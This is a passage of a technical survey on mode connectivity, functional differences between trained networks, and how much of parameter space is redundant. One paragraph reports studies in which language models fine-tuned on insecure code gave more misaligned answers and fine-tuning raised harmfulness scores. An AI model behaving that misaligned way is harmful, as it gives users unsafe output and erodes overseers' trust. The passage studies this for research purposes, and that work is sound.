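Mode connectivity concerns only the loss, and two networks with equal loss can make different predictions. Networks that make the same predictions on one dataset can also differ on another. If two networks compute the same function, they have the same predictions and the same loss on any dataset, but their internal features can still differ.

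### Equal accuracy with different errors

Suppose every image has two attributes, the shape of the object (x₁) and the background (x₂), each equal to 1 or −1. In the training images, both always match the label. Each network computes f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts the label from its sign. Network A has weights (1, 0) and uses only the shape, while network B has weights (0, 1) and uses only the background.

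On the straight line between A and B, the weights are (1−t, t) and the output on every training image equals the label. The training loss is therefore zero all along the line, so A and B are linearly mode connected.

In a set of ten test images, the shape is misleading in one and the background in another. A misclassifies the first and B the second, so both score 90% but disagree on those two images. Networks in the first half of the line make A's error and those in the second half make B's, so accuracy is 90% on either side of the midpoint. If the backgrounds were random and the shapes reliable, A would score 100% and B about 50%.

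Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, work out how often two networks would disagree if their errors were independent. With accuracies a and b and C classes, the share of examples is

a(1−b) + b(1−a) + (1−a)(1−b)(C−2)/(C−1)

For two networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes, this gives 18.9%.

### Disagreement between training runs

Real networks disagree less than this, because some images are hard for all of them, but they do disagree. The errors of Draxler and colleagues' deep classifiers overlap by at most 70%. If this figure is a share of each network's errors, two ResNet-20s with an error rate of 8.5% disagree on at least 5.1% of the images. Reordering neurons can't remove such disagreements. Taken literally, Entezari and colleagues' suggestion that all basins might be "basically the same function" is therefore false for these networks.

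Fort and colleagues compared networks saved at different points of one training run with networks from separate runs. Predictions were similar within a run and much less similar between runs. The gap remained on unfamiliar inputs. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 classified photographs of house numbers, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart their predicted probabilities are, was 0.153 within a run and 0.384 between runs. Similarly, *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) plots the loss landscapes of three independent networks, which look alike on familiar images but clearly differ on unfamiliar ones.

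Fort and colleagues also followed a curved low-loss path between two separately trained networks. Accuracy stayed fairly constant along it, but the predictions changed.

Ensembles give indirect evidence of the same kind. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, which helps only if the networks don't all make the same errors. Using ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, Garipov and colleagues combined the network at one endpoint of a curve with the network at position t. The ensemble's error began to fall at about t = 0.1. From t = 0.4 onwards, it was as low as the error of an ensemble of the two independent endpoints. Rescaling the weights couldn't produce this gain, because it doesn't change a network's predictions.

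The functions along a curve are still related to those at its ends. In *Traversing Between Modes in Function Space for Fast Ensembling*, Yun, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to predict the output at the middle of a curve from the endpoints' internal features. On CIFAR-10, its predictions had an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. But the output at the middle of a different curve matched the same target with an R² of 0.87, which means that much of the similarity is common to all networks that learn the task.

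### How much variety one basin holds

In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) tested whether different functions require different basins, as these comparisons might suggest. They built ensembles inside one basin by forking a partly trained ResNet-20 into five copies. Averaging the copies' weights barely reduced accuracy, so the copies shared a basin. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

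| Data | Single network | Ensemble of five forked copies | Ensemble of five independent networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.4 | 75.9 | 78.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 55.4 | 59.8 | 62.9 |

The forked copies provide about four fifths of the independent ensemble's gain on CIFAR-10, and between half and three fifths on the harder datasets. Linearly connected networks therefore differ in useful ways, though less than independent ones do.

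Lion and colleagues then used distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs, to transfer what the independent networks had learned into networks within a single basin. This closed much of the remaining gap. A basin therefore contains more varied functions than ordinary training finds in it.

Reordering the neurons of the independent networks keeps all the networks' variety, but weight matching didn't bring them into one basin. Random averages of the five matched networks were 26 percentage points less accurate than the individual networks on CIFAR-10 and 45 points less on CIFAR-100.

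### Text classifiers that form clusters

Barriers sometimes separate networks that generalise differently. The best-known case starts with *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), which fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the final layer's initial weights and the order of the data. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models agreed on 93.1% of the examples on average. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on only about 72%.

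They differed much more on HANS, a diagnostic test for shortcuts. For example, a model that only checks for shared words will wrongly answer that "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat scared the dog".

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) measured the loss on the straight lines between these models. They used the convexity gap, the largest barrier on any stretch of the line, so it also registers a rise that begins in a dip. Grouping the models by this measure gave one large cluster and one of 12 models. They repeated the experiment with 100 models that recognise paraphrased questions and 48 that judge grammar. The table gives average scores, as accuracy for MNLI, F1 for paraphrases and Matthews correlation for grammar.

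| Task | Ordinary test, larger cluster | Ordinary test, smaller cluster | Diagnostic test, larger cluster | Diagnostic test, smaller cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 0.844 | 0.839 | 0.301 | 0.096 |
| Paraphrases | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| Grammar | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The diagnostic test for MNLI contains only sentence pairs where shared words suggest the wrong answer. The smaller cluster behaves much like a model that ignores word order. The larger cluster does better, but at 30% accuracy it still relies on shared words most of the time.

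The other two tasks provide less evidence. Relative to the spread within the larger cluster, the paraphrase clusters differ more clearly on the ordinary test than on the diagnostic one, so they may reflect the models' general quality rather than their strategy. The smaller grammar cluster contains only one model.

Juneja and colleagues also trained curved paths between the two MNLI clusters. The MNLI loss stayed nearly constant along these paths, but the loss on the diagnostic test rose to a peak. Networks along such a curve therefore don't necessarily share a strategy, even if both endpoints generalise well.

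Other findings limit what we can conclude from the barriers. The plain distance between the models' parameters also predicted their diagnostic scores well, so the barrier may add no information beyond that distance. Weight matching returned the original neuron order, as it did for Kwok and colleagues' transformers, so it may have missed a better alignment. Fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pretraining, had barriers of similar size but no clear clusters. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless summarise the result as if it held for language models in general.

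### Models that rely on a planted cue

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* uses a more controlled design, in which the researchers choose which shortcut a network can learn. The paper defines mechanisms by invariance. A network is invariant to an attribute if changing that attribute doesn't raise its loss, and two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same attributes.

One dataset added a 3 × 3 box to CIFAR-10 images, and the box's position revealed the class. Networks trained with the box came to rely on it, while those trained without it had to use the image itself. A low-loss quadratic curve joined the two kinds of network, but the straight line between them had a loss barrier even after activation matching.

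The researchers then fine-tuned the networks trained with the box on images without it. With small or medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped relying on the box.

They therefore tried to remove the reliance on the box by deliberately creating a barrier. They fine-tuned the network on 2,500 clean images with two extra terms in the loss. A barrier term raises the loss along the line between the fine-tuned network and the original, and a feature term makes the average internal features of each class similar with and without the box. The table gives accuracy in per cent for networks whose original training data had the box in 60% of images. In the last column, each image is replaced with a random one, so only the box indicates the class.

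| Fine-tuning | No box | Correct box | Random box | Correct box, random image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Feature term only | 75.8 | 93.0 | 69.3 | 24.4 |
| Both terms | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

The networks in the first and last rows perform almost equally well on clean images, yet one network's predictions follow the box and the other's do not. The feature term alone achieves most of the improvement with random boxes, so the barrier is only part of the explanation. On another dataset, the barrier term without the feature term produced a network that still used the cue, but in reverse, doing worse with the correct cue than with no cue.

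### Testing the inference in both directions

Based on such results, the researchers conjecture that two trained networks are mechanistically dissimilar if no architectural symmetry makes them linearly connected. They prove this only for a simplified task and a network with one hidden layer. Much of their evidence tests the reverse claim, because it starts with networks built to differ and then finds a barrier between them. A direct test would start with pairs that still have a barrier after the best possible alignment and check whether their mechanisms differ.

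If two networks have not been aligned, a barrier between them does not show that they compute different things. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compared all 1,225 pairs among 50 transformers trained on a problem from number theory. Each transformer was about 99% accurate, but accuracy on the line between two of them fell by 56 percentage points on average, and every pair had a barrier. The paper nevertheless describes the networks as functionally equivalent.

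Even after alignment, the inference fails for arbitrary parameter settings. Ainsworth and colleagues built two networks by hand that give the same outputs, but no reordering connects them. This example doesn't contradict the conjecture, which covers only networks that training finds. A harder case is a pair of ordinary ResNet-20s trained on the same images from different seeds. Matching leaves a clear barrier between them, although both presumably rely on much the same attributes. Either a better alignment exists, or their mechanisms differ in a way that a short list of attributes doesn't capture, or the conjecture is false.

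Even in simple cases, two networks with no barrier between them can still use different mechanisms. The shape and background networks at the start of this section have no barrier between them but rely on different attributes. The researchers acknowledge this possibility. They suggest that two mechanisms must be about equally complex for a straight line to connect them. Both mechanisms in the shape and background example are linear, whereas a box is much easier to detect than an object.

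The very wide networks in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* are another exception, because they can connect without sharing features.

### The same function with different activations

Researchers also compare internal activations to judge whether two networks work alike. A common method is to compute the inner product of a network's hidden activation vectors for every pair of inputs. The resulting table, called a representational similarity matrix, doesn't depend on the order of the neurons.

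The matrix can change completely while the function stays the same. Take a network that computes relu(x₁) with one hidden neuron, and add a second neuron, relu(cx₂), with an output weight of zero. The activations for three inputs are:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P = (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Q = (1, 1) | 1 | c |
| R = (0, 1) | 0 | c |

The inner product is 1 for P and Q, and c² for Q and R. With c = 0.1, Q looks most like P. With c = 10, it looks most like R, although the network computes relu(x₁) in both cases.

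Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, develop this into a general theory for networks with one hidden layer. The symmetries they study change the activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. Among ReLU networks that solve XOR, they find pairs that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices, and other pairs that compute different functions but have highly correlated matrices.

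For ReLU networks, the range of possible correlations with any fixed reference matrix grows with width until it reaches limits that don't depend on the function the network computes. If the number of test inputs is at most one more than the number of input dimensions, these limits are usually −1 and 1. With 100 test images, about 4,950 spare neurons are enough to reach these limits.

Training may not produce such extreme cases. Theiss and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, choosing the equivalent network with the smallest total squared weights gives a unique similarity matrix. Idle neurons then contribute nothing, and each remaining feature counts in proportion to its role in the function. Weight decay pushes networks toward this smallest-weight solution but doesn't guarantee that they reach it.

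Activation comparisons can also work in practice. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) applied two such comparisons to the fine-tuned BERT models. Both distinguished the models that relied on shared words from those that generalised better, using only ordinary MNLI examples. The models' common pretrained starting point probably helped, since it leaves less room for arbitrary differences in the features.

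### Barriers and behaviour on new inputs

More recent studies confirm that networks with similar training can behave differently on new inputs, but they don't connect the differences to barriers. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned Pythia language models from different pretraining seeds on facts about invented people, cities and countries, then tested them on questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy ranged from 30% to 54% among the 410-million-parameter models. A weak 160-million-parameter model improved from 22% to 40% when it imitated a strong model's internal features.

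*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) took checkpoints from different stages of pretraining and fine-tuned them on insecure code. Some then gave measurably more misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while others became slightly safer. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five fine-tuning runs of a small Llama model that differed only in their seed had harmfulness scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.82, though some of this spread may come from randomness in generating the answers.

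A barrier is most informative between models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, because differences in neuron order are unlikely to have caused it. Juneja and colleagues predicted the MNLI models' diagnostic scores from convexity gaps in the training loss alone, so a barrier can be a sign of a possible difference in strategy before a suitable test exists. It doesn't show what the difference is or which model will do better. Between independently trained networks, a barrier measured without aligning their neurons reveals almost nothing about behaviour, and one that remains after alignment may be due to a poor search for the best alignment.

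The absence of a barrier is even weaker evidence. It shows that the networks between the two endpoints perform well on the data used to measure the loss, but the endpoints can still respond differently to other inputs. Measuring the loss along the same line on data with a suspected cue removed or randomised is more informative, because it can reveal a reliance on the cue that doesn't show up on the original data.

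## How much of the landscape is functionally redundant

Many points in parameter space compute exactly or nearly the same function. The share that is redundant depends on whether one counts separate settings, dimensions, volume or bytes of storage. It also depends on whether "the same" means agreement on every possible input or close agreement on a sample. For a single network, reasonable choices give answers from below 0.1% to above 99.9%.

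### Order and scale in a small network

A ReLU network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output has 13 parameters: six incoming weights, three outgoing weights and four biases. Its hidden neurons can be ordered in 3! = 6 ways. Keeping only one ordering of each network leaves a sixth of parameter space, but that sixth still has 13 dimensions.

Accounting for rescaling, by contrast, removes one dimension per neuron, leaving ten. Each neuron has a free scale, which we can fix, for example, by requiring the squares of its incoming weights and bias to sum to 1.

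To compare the two effects, suppose each parameter can take only 100 or only 1,000 values. The table gives the approximate number of settings.

| Settings counted | 100 values per parameter | 1,000 values per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 10²⁶ | 10³⁹ |
| One ordering of each network | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| One ordering and one scale of each network | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 × 10²⁹ |

Reordering accounts for a factor of six on both grids, while rescaling accounts for a factor of a million on the coarse grid and a billion on the fine one.

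### Counting functions

A covering number counts functions instead of settings. It is the smallest number of functions needed so that every function the architecture can compute lies within ε of one of them on every input. For a network with S parameters, all limited to a fixed range, the standard upper bound is of order ε^(−S). Deng and colleagues use symmetry to lower it to

(C/G) · ε^(−(S−H))

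Here H is the number of neurons or channels that one can rescale freely, G is the number of orderings, and C doesn't depend on ε. For the small network, S − H is 10 and G is 6. Shen had already divided the bound by G in 2024, but kept the exponent at S.

The exponent S − H can't be improved in general. Division by G is also the best possible for networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, Deng and colleagues prove this only if reordering and rescaling almost always explain why two settings compute the same function. Hidden symmetries might violate that assumption, but if they give each function at most m separate orbits, the lower bound falls only by a further factor of m.

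For a hidden layer of 128 neurons, G is 128!, or about 3.86 × 10²¹⁵. With ε = 0.01, the lower exponent reduces the bound by another factor of 10²⁵⁶. How much these factors matter depends on the size of the original bound. The table leaves out the constant C.

| | 1 input | 784 inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 385 | 100,609 |
| Bound without symmetry | 10⁷⁷⁰ | 10²⁰¹²¹⁸ |
| After removing scale | 10⁵¹⁴ | 10²⁰⁰⁹⁶² |
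| After removing scale and order | 10²⁹⁸ | 10²⁰⁰⁷⁴⁶ |

Statistical guarantees depend on the logarithm of the covering number, which corresponds to the exponents in this table. Symmetry lowers the exponent by 61% with one input but by only 0.23% with 784 inputs.

Deng and colleagues also bound the error of regression with Gaussian noise when the true function is itself such a network. With n examples, the expected squared error of least squares is at most of order (S − H) ln(n)/n, and no method can guarantee an error much below (S − H)/n times the noise variance when n is large. The effective number of parameters is therefore S − H, which for the network with 784 inputs is only 0.13% less than S. Exact symmetries remove far too few parameters to explain why wide networks with more parameters than training examples can generalise.

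### How fast the low-loss volume shrinks

Most settings close to a trained network aren't exact copies of it, but many have almost the same loss. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models with redundant parameters, describes how many. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

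where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. If λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, which means that a relatively large region around the solution works nearly as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes solutions with a large λ as more complex and less degenerate.

Two losses on the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1 show the difference. For the loss a² + b², the points with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε, with area

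πε

so λ is 1. For the loss a²b², the condition is |ab| < √ε, which gives a cross-shaped region around the two axes. In the quarter of the square where a and b are positive, b can take any value up to 1 as long as a is below √ε. Beyond that, b must stay below √ε/a. The area in this quarter is

√ε + ∫ from √ε to 1 of (√ε/a) da = √ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε))

and the whole region has four times this area:

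4√ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε))

Here λ is ½ and m is 2.

| ε | Area for a² + b² | Area for a²b² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.032 |

At ε = 0.0001, the cross has about 700 times the area of the disc, although both losses have two parameters and a minimum of zero.

The network f(x) = abx has loss a²b² on the single example x = 1 with target 0. The loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the zero-loss set consists of both axes. Around a point on only one axis, such as (½, 0), λ is still ½ but m is 1, so the logarithm comes from the crossing at the origin.

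A loss that rises quadratically in all d directions has λ = d/2, so each direction contributes ½. According to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), a direction along which the loss rises only as the fourth power contributes ¼, and one along which the loss stays constant contributes nothing. The 13-parameter network's λ could be at most 6.5 if the loss changed in every direction, but its three rescaling directions lower that limit to 5. The six orderings of its hidden units don't affect λ, because λ depends only on the loss near one solution and the reordered copies lie elsewhere.

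Unlike sharpness, the coefficient λ stays the same under smooth changes of coordinates, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes. In the earlier example with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², the minima at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have λ = ½, although the second is about 50 times as sharp.

### Estimates for a billion-parameter model

Exact local learning coefficients are hard to derive even for small networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds at singular points, such as the crossing in the last example, where an earlier formula doesn't directly apply. In some cases that formula's results differ widely from the known values.

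For large networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling parameter settings near the trained one, where a number τ sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. They then multiply the average rise in loss by τ. For a quadratic loss in d dimensions, the average rise is d/(2τ), so the estimate is d/2, the correct value. Researchers have applied such methods to Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

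Ji and colleagues found a serious problem with these estimates in Pythia-1B. Under standard settings, sampling moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer came from the region around the solution. When the pull towards the trained weights was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the pull itself largely determined the estimate.

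They therefore measured each of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward layers separately, using only draws that nearly preserved its predictions on a bracket-matching task. Within that region the loss was almost exactly quadratic. At a small radius, the average loss differed from what its curvature predicts by only 0.04%. For a quadratic loss, the sampling estimate is

½ · Σᵢ sμᵢ/(1 + sμᵢ)

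where μᵢ is the curvature in direction i and s, the resolution, grows with τ and with the allowed spread of the draws. A direction counts for about ½ if its curvature is well above 1/s, and for almost nothing if it is well below.

Suppose three directions have curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01. The estimate is 0.75 at s = 1, about 1.25 at s = 100 and about 1.5 at s = 10,000, where it levels off because all three directions count. In Pythia-1B, the estimate never levelled off. As s rose from 10,000 to 1,000,000, it grew about fourfold with each tenfold increase in s, and even faster beyond that. There was no clear gap between directions that matter and directions that don't, so the "effective number of parameters" depended on the chosen resolution.

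This fits other findings about curvature. In their review, Huang and Deng report that trained networks generally have a few large curvature values and many spread near zero. They attribute a dense cluster of zeros to symmetry, but wide ReLU networks have too few known continuous symmetries to explain most of that cluster. Most of the nearly flat directions in these networks must have another cause, such as training data that don't constrain them.

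The estimates may still be useful for comparing parts of a network. Ji and colleagues' estimates for the 144 components had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the effect of removing each one, but the correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

### The chance of drawing a trained network at random

The learning coefficient describes how fast a volume shrinks, but two regions with the same coefficient can differ enormously in size. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume itself:

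1. Start at the trained network and choose a random direction.
2. Find how far one can go before the predictions differ from the original ones by more than 0.01 nats of KL divergence on average, and call this distance r.
3. Repeat for many directions and average rⁿ, where n is the number of parameters.

The average, multiplied by a known constant, gives the volume. To turn the volume into a probability, they weight each point by how likely random initialisation is to produce it. For Pythia-31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, the result is roughly

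1 in 10^360,000,000

This is about twelve orders of magnitude per parameter. It depends heavily on the weighting, because if training has moved the weights to values that are very rare at initialisation, the probability is tiny even when the region around the trained network is large.

The true probability is probably higher, because a few unusually long directions can make up nearly all the volume. With 1,000 parameters, a direction that is 10% longer than another contributes 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴¹, times as much to the average. Random sampling almost always misses the longest directions, and Scherlis and Belrose note that the simple estimate is, with high probability, millions of orders of magnitude too small. They therefore sample flatter directions more often and correct for this in the average. This raises the estimate, but they acknowledge that they don't know how close it is to the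 true value.

The region also includes only networks connected to the trained one by a straight line that stays within the limit. It can therefore miss rescaled copies, which lie along curves, and it leaves out distant reordered copies. Including the reordered copies would barely change the total. For example, the 10³⁵¹⁶⁰ orderings of VGG-16 would change an exponent of 360 million by only 0.01%.

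When Scherlis and Belrose varied the limit on KL divergence, the estimated volume fell roughly as the limit to the power n/2, where n is the number of parameters, as if every parameter mattered. Estimates of the learning coefficient are well below n/2. They suggest that the difference arises because they measure changes in predictions instead of training loss, or because their weighting cuts off flat directions.

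The sampling method may also contribute. For example, the loss (u + v)² is flat along the line u = −v. In any other direction, the distance r at which the loss reaches ε is proportional to √ε, so r² is proportional to ε. A finite sample that misses the flat direction therefore gives a volume estimate proportional to ε, although the true volume within a bounded region is proportional to √ε.

Comparing the estimated volumes of different networks is more informative than the absolute figures. Scherlis and Belrose trained two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, one with an extra term in the loss that made it generalise badly. By the end of training, that version had the smaller estimated volume. This is consistent with the volume hypothesis, which holds that training tends to find functions that generalise well because they take up more of parameter space.

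### Posteriors after merging the copies

The posterior, the distribution that Bayesian training tries to learn, has a peak for every copy of a solution made by reordering its neurons. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) show in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* that these copies are equally likely and that rescaling spreads them out further. They trained a network with two hidden neurons 10,000 times, and the main peak in the distribution of its output weights appeared twice, once for each order of the neurons. Rochussen (2024) fixes some weights in *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* to remove all but one of these copies, a method similar to the fixed-weight networks of Lim and colleagues.

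Weight decay makes some rescaled copies of a network more likely than others. A single ReLU neuron with weights (c, 1/c) has a total squared weight of c² + 1/c², which is smallest at c = 1. Laurent and colleagues prove that every network has exactly one scaling with the smallest total. Weight decay could in principle remove this redundancy, but when they used it to train small classifiers with 392 parameters, none reached the smallest total.

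Spare neurons create redundancy that weight decay can't remove even in principle. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, studies ReLU networks with one hidden layer and weight decay in the limit of unlimited data, when the function is known exactly. If the network has just the M neurons that the function needs, the posterior shrinks to M! equally likely points. If it has more, several neurons can share the work of one. For example, two neurons can compute relu(x) together if both weights of one are √c and both weights of the other are √(1−c):

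c · relu(x) + (1−c) · relu(x) = relu(x)

The squared weights sum to 2c + 2(1−c) = 2 for every c between 0 and 1, so the weight decay penalty is the same for all these settings.

In an example from Şimşek and colleagues, three neurons can share the computation of two in six ways, each with one free dimension. Four neurons can share it in 14 ways, each with two free dimensions. More data can't distinguish between these parameter settings because they all make the same predictions.

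With a limited training set, different functions remain even after merging all the copies. Laurent and colleagues report that ensemble members can reach modes that aren't functionally equivalent. The number of distinct functions depends on how much disagreement is tolerated. The fine-tuned BERT models described earlier agreed on 93.1% of examples on average, so a typical pair counts as one function if the limit is 10% and as two if it is 5%.

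### Choosing the cheapest equivalent network

Koike-Akino (2026), in *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, measures redundancy in bytes. Some equivalent settings compress to a smaller file than others. Consider a network that multiplies its input by A and then by B:

A = [2 4; 4 8], B = [½ ¼; 1 ½]

Halving the first row of A and doubling the first column of B leaves the product BA unchanged. So does dividing the second row of A by four and multiplying the second column of B by four. The matrices become

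A′ = [1 2; 1 2], B′ = [1 1; 2 2]

The eight entries now have only two distinct values instead of six, which makes them easier to compress.

For real language models, Koike-Akino searches for such changes step by step. The program proposes a change, compresses the whole model with the standard compressor Zstandard, and keeps the change if the file gets smaller and the model's behaviour stays within a set limit. The table shows the savings for SmolLM2-135M, a small language model that compresses to 208.5 MB without any changes. The last column gives the average KL divergence from the original predictions on text the search didn't use.

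| Changes allowed | Saving | Share of file | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact symmetries only | 14.4 KB | 0.007% | 0 |
| Small changes in predictions, basic search | 12.8 MB | 6.2% | 0.002 |
| Small changes in predictions, widest search | 43.4 MB | 20.8% | 0.010 |

"Exact" here means that the stored model had zero output error on the test inputs. This is stricter than a mathematical identity, because rounding the new weights for storage can break the identity.

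Exact symmetries save little space, even though networks have so many possible neuron orderings, because the number of bits needed to specify an ordering is only the logarithm of the number of orderings. The digit classifier with three hidden layers of 512 neurons has about 4 × 10³⁴⁹⁹ orderings, but specifying one takes only about 1.5 KB. The whole network takes up 3.7 MB at four bytes per parameter, so even a perfect compressor could save only about 0.04% by ignoring the order of the neurons.

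The much larger savings come from rounding weights and setting small ones to zero, so the model stores more precision than it needs. For SmolLM2-360M, the largest saving was 23.4%, but perplexity on a word-prediction test rose by 5%. A slightly stricter limit saved 23.3% and raised perplexity by only 2.4%. The search considers only a few types of change, so better searches may find more redundancy.

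### Why there is no single percentage

In the digit classifier, all but about one in 4 × 10³⁴⁹⁹ parameter settings are reordered copies, but only 0.16% of the dimensions are redundant, and neuron order accounts for only 0.04% of the bytes. All three figures are correct and describe exact symmetries of the same network.

Near-copies require further choices, because each measure has its own standard for treating two networks as the same.

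| Measure | What counts as the same | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covering number | Outputs within ε on every input | How often training finds each function |
| Learning coefficient | Loss within ε of the minimum, as ε approaches zero | Distant copies, and the actual size of the region |
| Local volume | Predictions within a fixed average KL divergence | Distant copies, and nearby ones off any straight low-divergence line |
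| Posterior with copies merged | Settings related by known symmetries | Different functions that are nearly the same |
| Compressed size | Behaviour within a limit on sample text | Redundancy that the search or compressor can't use |

Even at the same tolerance, estimates of redundancy aren't comparable. Scherlis and Belrose allow a KL divergence of up to 0.01 nats, and for one small language model, the region within that limit has a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000. For SmolLM2-135M, the largest saving has about the same KL divergence and makes the file 21% smaller. Near-copies can be that rare even when a fifth of the stored information is unnecessary, because a region can extend some way in millions of directions and still occupy almost none of the space.

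Measures based on training loss also count some parameter settings as redundant even though they compute different functions. In the earlier example with shapes and backgrounds, the squared training loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², where w₁ is the weight on the shape and w₂ the weight on the background. The loss is zero everywhere on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1, so its learning coefficient is ½ instead of 1, although the networks on that line rely on the background to different degrees. If shape and background sometimes conflicted in the training data, the loss would constrain both weights and the coefficient would be 1. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues distinguish symmetries that preserve the function on every input from those that preserve it only on particular data.
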